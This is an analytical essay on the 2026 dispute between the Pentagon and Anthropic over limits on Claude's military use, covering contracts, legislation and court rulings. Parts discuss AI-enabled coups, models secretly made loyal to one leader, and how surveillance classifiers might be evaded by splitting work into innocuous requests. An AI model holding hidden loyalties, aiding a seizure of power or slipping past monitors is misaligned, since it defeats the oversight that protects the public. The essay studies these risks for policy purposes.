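So far only the government has ordered Claude out of military use, but Emil Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon would make exceptions to the phase-out if a sensitive operation still needed the model. In April, while government lawyers were calling Anthropic a risk to national security, the administration was moving to deploy the company's newer Mythos model across federal agencies. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic was not "consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage.

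The operational argument is therefore weak when applied to what Anthropic could do in 2026, but it will probably get stronger. If private companies come to supply most of the military's workforce, as Patel expects, a company that could withdraw its share would matter far more to a president than Musk does in the example.

### Ben Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks Luckey's argument is good. Thompson's own argument, which he calls "more basic and brutal", does not depend on whether the government is democratic.

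Thompson begins with international law, which he considers "fake" because no one has the power to enforce it against strong states. In his view, what a country can get away with depends on its weapons. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already has a nuclear arsenal. In January, Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson takes the comparison seriously and argues that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy the company.

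Thompson grants that current models are nowhere near rivaling the military. But Amodei himself predicts that they will become enormously powerful, and a company that controlled such models and claimed the right to decide for itself how others used them would be a rival center of power. Thompson thinks that either Anthropic will accept a "subservient position" and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed.

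Others in the industry made the same prediction more bluntly. According to Fortune (2026), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told a conference in March that companies that take away white-collar jobs and also refuse to work with the military should expect the government to nationalize their technology.

Wiblin thinks this may well be right as a prediction, but he objects that Thompson moves from what powerful governments tend to do to what everyone else should accept. A predictable act, such as a robbery, can still be wrong. Thompson writes that an independent power of this kind "simply isn't tolerable", which is a judgment, and nothing about Iran or North Korea supports it. The argument is also weaker within a country than between countries, because American courts can rule against the government, as Lin did in August.

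Wiblin's other objection has held up less well. In March he argued that Thompson's reasoning could not have motivated the Pentagon. Officials who thought companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, he said, would have looked at the whole industry, proposed legislation, guarded the designs against Chinese theft and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead, they had punished one company over a contract. The government has since gone further. In June it made Anthropic turn off its newest models. By October, Trump had named four officials, including Michael, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). These steps are closer to what Thompson forecast, though the president has taken most of them without Congress, which Thompson wanted to share in the decision.

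### Whether AI is like a nuclear weapon

Thompson's argument depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons in the respects that matter, and Patel doubts that it does. A nuclear bomb has one use, while Patel thinks AI is more like industrialization, which changed every part of the economy and also produced new weapons, including aerial bombardment and chemical arms. He argues that by Thompson's logic, governments could have seized any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused their terms. Free societies instead mostly banned or regulated particular dangerous uses. Patel wants the same for AI, with laws against destructive uses such as cyberattacks and further laws on what the government itself may do.

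The comparison supports his argument less than he suggests. Industrial societies did direct private factories in wartime, and the Defense Production Act grew out of that history. But the act did not give presidents a general right to ruin a firm that refused an order.

Patel also replies that the Pentagon could have bought a frontier model from about half a dozen competitors, whereas Thompson imagines that only one company can build the bomb. According to Crootof, xAI quickly agreed to supply its model Grok without restrictions. A government that can sign a voluntary contract with a competitor has little reason to seize control of the company that refused.

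This reply depends on the market staying competitive, as Patel admits. He agrees that if only one organization could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use its lead to take over the world, that organization should not be a private company. He says he disagrees with people who want the state in charge mainly because they expect one winner, while he expects many companies at every layer of the supply chain.

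Thompson's own views fit the nuclear comparison poorly. In the same article he argues that as AI spreads, the best defense against it will be more AI, so open models make the world safer. Hardly anyone would say this about publishing a warhead design. He is best read as arguing, with Amodei as his target, that anyone who believes AI is like a nuclear weapon should expect the state to treat it as one. This argument has much less force for someone who never accepted the comparison.

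Luckey would keep some dangerous technologies under close state control from the start, but let private companies develop others and sell the finished product to the state. In a May interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he said that nobody should develop nuclear weapons speculatively and then look for a buyer, and that private research on defenses against biological weapons needs government supervision because a company could profit from an outbreak. Anduril's autonomous fighter, on which the company spent $900 million of its own money, is an example of the second kind.

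Nuclear history also offers a warning about government control. In the United States, the president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published on the security site War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, that members of Congress have proposed bills to limit it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. She finds the comparison with AI useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, including the heads of AI companies who decide when to release a model. Thompson would take that power away from Amodei, but the nuclear precedent suggests that it might then go to one other person.

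### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the idea of a national project

The proposal to put the most powerful AI under state control is older than the Anthropic dispute. In his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost everything. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote, in a passage Patel quotes. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether they needed a government-led program, and that the AI companies would in effect become part of it.

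Officials soon adopted his comparison. Gibbons notes that a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But officials have not copied the Manhattan Project's structure. CAFE's *Is America really at war over AI* contrasts that project with the Genesis Mission, a federal program that promises advances in fusion energy and medicine but relies on private partners, on commercial terms that officials had yet to settle. The government owned the bomb that the Manhattan Project built, and Congress had declared the war it was for.

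People who favor state control do so for different reasons. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a national-security case for moving fast, describing Chinese laboratories as genuine contenders even without espionage. Spencer Ackerman is more worried about AI's owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave to oligarchs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors give up on them. A laboratory run for the public's benefit and a secret program to outrun China would need very different rules, so agreeing on state ownership would leave most of those rules undecided.

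The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March that nationalizing AI would lose the race it is meant to win. According to TBPN Digest's summary in *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), his objection is about organizational capacity rather than ideology. In June, Adam Thierer wrote in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major revolution in communications technology has brought calls for sweeping political control. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, though earlier technologies did not threaten to replace most of a state's workers.

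Patel agrees with Aschenbrenner that it is crazy to entrust superintelligence to private companies, but he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better, because "nobody is qualified" to oversee it.

A single project would also be dangerous because it would put the most capable systems under one command. When several companies compete, a president who wants to use AI improperly has to find one that will agree, and people at the others can object. In a single project, the president would need only his own appointees to agree, which would also make it easier for a small group to use AI in a coup. *America's Superintelligence Project* recognizes that superintelligence "would concentrate power in unprecedented ways" and asks for safeguards modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that nobody can wield it unchecked. But the American nuclear chain of command gives the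 president sole authority to launch. It keeps junior officers from acting alone but does very little to restrain the president. A national project would need something stricter, such as requiring the consent of several independent officials.

Patel's crux makes this harder. He would give up on private control if a lone builder had no rivals, but a government that took over in that case would have no other supplier of comparable AI to restrain it.

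Washington can gain much of this control without owning anything. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautions that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, and finds that both governments are increasing their oversight without fully taking over the labs. A formal American project would at least need money from Congress, which could set rules by statute about who commands it. The Super Intelligence Force has no such statute. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, asks why Trump seems to believe that he alone should govern the technology.

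### Where Thompson agrees with Anthropic's defenders

Thompson's view of surveillance is close to that of the people he is arguing against. Like Patel, he thinks privacy depended largely on surveillance being difficult, and he calls AI a "friction solvent". He understands why Anthropic's refusal appealed to people. He even says of the Snowden revelations that one might have hoped telephone companies would take a similar stand. It is hard to see how he can wish those companies had refused the government and also think Anthropic should not have done so.

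Thompson wants new laws and stronger oversight by people who answer to the public. Amodei and Patel want new laws too, so they disagree with him about what should happen until Congress passes them. Thompson thinks relying on an unelected executive in the meantime leads to an "even more despotic future". Anthropic's defenders are more afraid of officials who are free to use the gaps in current law as they like. The choice between these positions might not matter much if Congress acted within a year or two. If it doesn't, Thompson's position leaves decisions about the surveillance that worries him to the agencies that would carry it out.

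## The case for limits set by law, contract and technical checks

Some people want written rules to set the limits, rather than the supplier or the officials using the model. They also want someone other than those officials to check that the rules are followed. OpenAI said it had won terms of this kind from the Pentagon on the same night that Hegseth acted against Anthropic.

### What OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed

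A day later, OpenAI published excerpts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Anthropic had insisted on the first two. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to accept. Most of the limits in the original excerpts only refer to laws and policies that already existed.

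The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control", so the clause has no effect on weapons that no such rule covers. The original surveillance wording ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It did not mention data that the government buys, which was Amodei's main example.

Critics quickly noticed the gaps, and on 2 March OpenAI published two additions. The first bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home. The second extends the ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised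 more questions about how readily it would do the government's bidding.

The additions improved the contract. The ban on using bought data is close to what Anthropic had reportedly sought and failed to get. Read literally, it is also broader than a ban on mass surveillance, since it would cover the deliberate tracking of one person. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the additions. Intelligence agencies have long described their collection of Americans' messages as "incidental" when the target was a foreigner, and officials could describe an AI system's work in the same way.

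OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites a dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the ban on directing weapons depends on whatever law or policy "requires", with no date given.

### Safeguards that the supplier runs itself

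OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards than on the wording of its contract. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs classifiers, which are programs that screen for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work alongside government staff. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with its installed copy of Claude, so OpenAI can fairly claim that its own limits are easier to enforce.

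The Pentagon accepted a contract under which OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update the classifiers itself. This is hard to reconcile with the government's stated fear of sabotage by Anthropic, which had no access to the installed model.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, defended the deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on his blog, Windows on Theory, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He would have preferred his company to stay out of weapons and spying. He thinks commentators spent too long parsing the contract, which matters to him mainly as a shared understanding of what the models will not do. He was glad that it ruled out domestic mass surveillance, including surveillance using bought data, and even happier that it excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now, because they do the most sensitive work.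 OpenAI's leaders have promised to announce any change to that exclusion.

Barak also notes that the contract does not cover domestic agencies such as the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He offers this as reassurance, but it also limits what the deal can achieve, because those agencies do much of the federal government's policing of people in the United States. Any restrictions on their use of AI would have to come from elsewhere.

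He admits that the Pentagon gives up little by accepting the weapons ban. Militaries want autonomous drones largely because an enemy can jam a radio link, and a drone without that link cannot use a large model in the cloud. He thinks OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, as AI reportedly did in Iran, and says the company must not allow this without very extensive testing.

Barak argues that safeguards against mass surveillance don't need to be perfect, because watching a whole population takes many requests. Suppose a classifier catches only one forbidden request in a hundred. If each miss is independent of the others, a program that makes 1,000 requests has about one chance in 23,000 of escaping notice. But the misses will probably not be independent. A classifier that mistakes one request for routine foreign intelligence will tend to misjudge similar requests too,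 and officials could divide the work into ordinary tasks such as matching names across two lists. Alerts also have to reach someone who can act on them.

Barak calls the contract's terms necessary but says it is too soon to know whether they are sufficient. He wants AI companies to test for and report on the risk of an AI-enabled takeover of democracy, as they do for biological weapons. He is confident that researchers could learn to measure this risk, but less confident that they will have enough time.

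### What existing rules cover

OpenAI's weapons clause depends heavily on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this standard without a person approving each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person can assess the surroundings, decide to deploy a weapon and then leave it to operate autonomously. A weapon that Amodei would call fully autonomous can therefore comply with the directive. If the directive does not require human control in OpenAI's sense, OpenAI's clause adds very little to it.

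The directive mostly governs who must give approval. Three senior officials review a weapon before formal development, and three review it before the military uses it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official in the earlier review is the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an "urgent military need".

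Everyone who applies, waives or rewrites the directive thus works for the executive branch. Congress has so far mainly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and must report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 defense act also requires it to notify the committees of any waiver in an unclassified document that gives the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

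In a memorandum on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. He also told it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal. The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress, so the directive alone is a poor safeguard against a defense secretary who wants fewer limits.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the definition excludes systems used solely for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The assessment could miss these systems, which is a serious gap if the concern is misuse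 by a small group.

European law leaves even more to national governments. The EU's AI Act restricts many uses of AI and bans some, including certain kinds of social scoring. But Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The act's preamble explains that national security remains each member state's responsibility. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies to that use. An army or spy agency that uses the system only for defense or national security has to follow only national and international law.

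### What Congress has drafted

Several Democratic senators introduced bills in 2026 to limit military AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct domestic surveillance of Americans, and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* describes another bill that would require an individual legal basis for using AI to monitor people in the United States, though it allows temporary waivers. Such bills rarely pass on their own, so their best chance is to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress treats as essential.

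The Senate Armed Services Committee put detailed rules into its version for 2027, which it approved in June by 18 votes to 9. The text would write the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that operators would also need ways to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it could still help to pick nuclear targets. The committee still urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

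Senator Elissa Slotkin told NOTUS that a place in the bill's base text meant both parties had agreed. But senators describe the surveillance limit more confidently than the drafting seems to justify. Her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) lists the limit among the bill's achievements and says that AI "cannot be used to spy on the American people". Liang found the protection less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they opposed mass domestic surveillance but still could not agree on terms, so a ban that leaves the details open might not restrain anyone.

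The bill has two other weak points. It doesn't mention the directive's waiver, so the deputy secretary might still be able to use it. It also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, giving it a year to update its own policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders who authorize, supervise and end each use of force. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged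 legislators to include robust limits. Representative Mike Rogers then introduced a new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Neither chamber had voted on it then, so none of the limits proposed for 2027 was yet law.

### Rules to prevent an AI-enabled coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could seize state power illegitimately by relying on AI instead of human supporters, a danger that these bills mostly do not address. They propose that government AI should not serve partisan interests, that militaries should buy AI systems from several providers, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

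A ban on partisan use has some precedent in law. Since 1998, a federal statute has barred the president and White House staff from asking the tax agency to audit a particular person. A similar rule for AI could require systems to refuse or report an order to choose targets by their politics, and to log who gave each instruction. Enforcing it would be difficult, because an official can give a model a list of names without revealing how he chose them. A president could quickly revoke the rule if it were only an executive order, whereas repealing a statute would take an act of Congress. If a supplier had trained the refusal into its model, the government would have to either get the supplier's help to remove it or switch to another model.

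Buying from several suppliers already has support in Washington for other reasons. In a June memorandum, Trump told security agencies to change their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The Senate committee's bill would also require competitive buying of AI hardware and cloud services, with priority for technology from several vendors, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. Using several suppliers works best as protection against a dishonest one. If one company secretly made its models loyal to its chief executive, it would control only part of the military's AI.

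A rule requiring the government to use several AI suppliers does much less to restrain a president. If every contract allows any lawful use and every model puts the president's orders first, the systems will all be obedient, whichever company supplies them. The military might also run them all through one platform, as it already does with several AI tools in Palantir's Maven, and whoever controlled that platform could bypass much of the protection that comes from having different suppliers. Procurement officials could also weaken the rule without repealing it by giving one company most of the work.

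The limit on one person's command would constrain the president directly, which also makes it the hardest limit to adopt. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so a small amount of AI may be enough to carry one out. A legislature could divide control among several commands, or require a second official's consent before AI forces operate inside the country. But the US Constitution makes the president commander in chief of all the armed forces, and courts might strike down a statute that put some of them outside his command.

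A less ambitious version would require every military system to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. The Forethought report describes military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. Legislators could settle that in advance. The Senate committee's bill would create a single command for robotics and autonomous systems, rather than dividing command as the report recommends. The new command would handle training and doctrine, though other commands would still direct the systems in operations.

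Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to seizing power. They think the safeguards would still help, because no leader acting alone can remove oversight or technically enforced terms of service, and because some leaders may never consider a coup unless they see an easy opportunity. The Anthropic dispute makes the first reason less reassuring, because although the government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms by itself, it could punish the company for keeping them and buy from competitors that accepted the government's terms.

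### Patel's objection to vague safety powers

Dwarkesh Patel objects to rules that give officials power over AI companies, but not to rules that limit the government's own conduct. He worries that if Congress lets officials act against AI that is "unsafe" under a loose definition, they will use that power to coerce companies. An official could decide, for instance, that a model which refuses to monitor protesters is a threat to national security. Patel would prefer laws that ban specific harmful uses, and separate laws on what the government may do with AI.

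The supply-chain designation supports his fear and also shows that careful drafting may not be enough. Congress aimed § 3252 at adversaries and attached conditions to it, yet Hegseth used it after a dispute over contract terms. The wording did help Anthropic in court, because it gave Lin a definite standard for judging Hegseth's conduct, which a general power over "unsafe" AI would not have done.

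Part of the Forethought proposal is vulnerable to the same abuse. It asks governments to make developers audit their models for secret loyalties, but an official who could decide what counts as disloyal might fail a model for putting the law above the president. Giving the job to auditors who answer to Congress would reduce this danger. The report recommends building technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive, but which of them had the final say would matter a great deal.

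A specific ban covers only the harmful uses that someone thought of in advance. Officials can buy Americans' records without a warrant partly because lawmakers did not anticipate a market in them. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons might expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. Expiry makes sense for technical requirements that could become obsolete, but it would be risky for a limit on surveillance, since a deadlocked Congress would let it lapse. A better ban would name the result, such as compiling a profile of a resident without a warrant, and apply regardless of what data or software the agency used.

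Patel gives a good reason to be wary of broad licensing powers over AI companies. But his objection barely applies to most of the limits discussed here, because a law that forbids the Pentagon to do something gives Hegseth no new way to threaten a supplier.

### Whether anyone can check secret use

All these limits are harder to enforce in classified work. Barak concedes that secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect, and says the public might never have heard about the National Security Agency's overreach if Snowden had not revealed it.

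OpenAI's engineers are better placed than Anthropic's were, because they have clearances and the company runs its own monitoring. But they cannot publish classified findings. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but the department could then use another supplier's model. OpenAI would also lose a customer, so it has some reason not to look closely for violations.

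Congress can demand more than a supplier can, but the phone-records program shows that access to secrets is not enough when legislators are unwilling to stop a program or not free to describe it. Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about the program. In 2011 two of them, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned publicly that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules prevented them from explaining that interpretation, and the program continued until after Snowden's disclosures two years later.

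Unclassified reporting would help with that. The notice that the Pentagon must send Congress about weapons waivers is a useful model because it has to give the reason openly, even if the details are in a classified annex. Congress could require similar reports on AI surveillance, such as a public count of the Americans whose data each agency's systems had analysed. The 2027 intelligence bill may partly do this. According to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, the version that passed committee includes measures to make intelligence agencies' use of AI more transparent and accountable.

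AI could also do some of the checking. Barak writes that it can scale up oversight just as it can scale up surveillance. A government inspector's office could never read every instruction that officials give to thousands of AI systems, but a model with access to the logs could, and could pass the suspicious ones to a person. A court or Congress would have to control this model, since officials who were misusing AI could tamper with one they controlled. The logs would also need technical protections that stop officials from editing them, which legislators could require by law now.

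## What the courts and later contracts have settled

Congress has not yet passed any of the limits proposed for 2027, so the rules now in force come mainly from two lawsuits and the contracts the Pentagon has signed since February. Anthropic won one lawsuit and lost the other, but the Pentagon needed to win only one. Both results stand for now because the lawsuits concerned different statutes.

### Why there were two cases

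Hegseth excluded Anthropic twice, once under § 3252 and once under § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws are similar, but § 3252 is about sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 act refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company. More officials can also use the 2018 act, because it gives the power to the head of any executive agency, not only to the Pentagon.

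The laws also lead to different courts. A supplier excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic challenged everything else in a trial court in San Francisco, where it could also bring constitutional claims against Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings. Judge Rita Lin could therefore rule on the whole campaign against the company except the exclusion under the 2018 act, which was all the D.C. Circuit could rule on. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit.

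Emil Michael accused Anthropic of suing in San Francisco because it expected a friendly judge there. At a conference in September, he called the Washington case "the more important one" and described the D.C. Circuit as a forum more oriented toward national security, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He was right about the case's importance, because either exclusion was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's most sensitive systems, so Anthropic had to win both cases to get back in.

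### The California rulings

On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Lin temporarily blocked the measures. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", and she called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace". The order required little of the Pentagon, though. Lin (2026) specified that the department did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order, and the two sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

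Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August without holding a trial, because she found no real dispute about the relevant facts. Her central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The company had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for them. The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that nothing a company says about its own contract negotiations can be protected speech. Lin disagreed, citing a 2018 decision on public-sector unions in which the Supreme Court recognized that bargaining over a contract can raise matters of great public concern.

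The argument over the government's motive was closer. The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years, and that nobody there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The penalties came a day after Amodei published his refusal. Hegseth complained in his announcement of Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and Michael cited the company's hostility in the press in his memorandum as a reason to distrust it.

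Lin also relied on a written statement by the government's lawyers that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing the new terms would not have prevented the designation. That inference seems hasty, because on 24 February Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic did not sign. The timing and the officials' own words are better evidence for her conclusion.

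Lin's distinction between the government as a customer and the government as a sovereign may be the most useful part of the ruling for later disputes. When officials decide whom to employ or buy from, courts give them more room to act on what a person or company has said, and weigh the speech against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin held that this lenient test did not apply, because a ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors went far beyond ending a contract. She added that the measures would have failed the test anyway, because they reached agencies with no part in national security and the government had no evidence that it needed anything so broad. At a hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticizing the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

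The designation under § 3252 also failed on the terms of the statute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California read the statute as addressing covert acts such as malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules required. It never explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

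Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". Under that decision, officials must tell a company the unclassified basis for such a label and let it reply before they apply it, unless there is a real emergency. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and the company could have replied that it had no way to do so. By the summer the government had stopped defending Michael's claim and spoke only of the risk from future models. The Associated Press's *Judge* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them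 as it would a piece of hardware. Every supplier's models may well be that hard to evaluate, not just Anthropic's.

Anthropic lost one claim. Lin found that it had not shown that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Her ruling therefore doesn't prevent a president from steering agencies away from a product for ordinary reasons, only from doing so to punish a critic.

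Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin underrated the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control" over lawful uses of its technology. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. His objection gives the Pentagon a good reason to stop buying Claude, which Lin allowed it to do, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using it.

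### The Washington rulings

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

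Anthropic had far more outside support than the government. More than a dozen groups filed briefs supporting it, including 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. Dean Ball and Dwarkesh Patel signed the same brief for Anthropic, although both had written that the Pentagon could reasonably reject the company's terms. The docket lists only one brief for the government, which Thayer filed.

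On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed the kind of risk the 2018 act covers. According to Stanciuc, he cited Claude's refusals of some government requests and a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an operation overseas. That dispute is a weak ground if it concerns the operation that an Anthropic executive reportedly asked about, because Amodei had assured the Pentagon that he did not object to that use. On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. He wrote that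 "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she thought the 2018 act covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. In her view, the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Lin had said something similar about § 3252. The words "any person" help the majority somewhat by removing the need to call Anthropic an adversary, but they only widen the group of people who might pose a risk. Someone must still be likely to sabotage or manipulate something, and it is a stretch to describe a published restriction that way.

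Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Pentagon had cited urgency to justify acting at once, but it gave itself six months to remove Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime, which seems inconsistent with an urgent threat.

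Full courts rarely agree to rehear a panel's decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit probably will in this case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the disagreement with Lin and the recent Hesai decision give the judges further reasons to take the case. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

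### What a government may now do to a supplier that refuses

Both courts accept that the Pentagon can refuse to buy a model that comes with restrictions. Its contracts can require suppliers to allow any lawful use, and it can give the work to someone else if they refuse. The September ruling also allows the Pentagon to exclude the supplier under the 2018 act, which keeps Claude out of the department's systems even when another contractor would have supplied it.

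Under Lin's ruling, the government can't use a president's order to cut a company off from all federal work because of what it said in public. Nor can it forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with that company. Before Lin blocked the measures, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about them, and the company estimated that they could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. The government later cited Anthropic's growth that spring as proof that the harm was slight, but Lin had blocked the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of how much harm they would have done.

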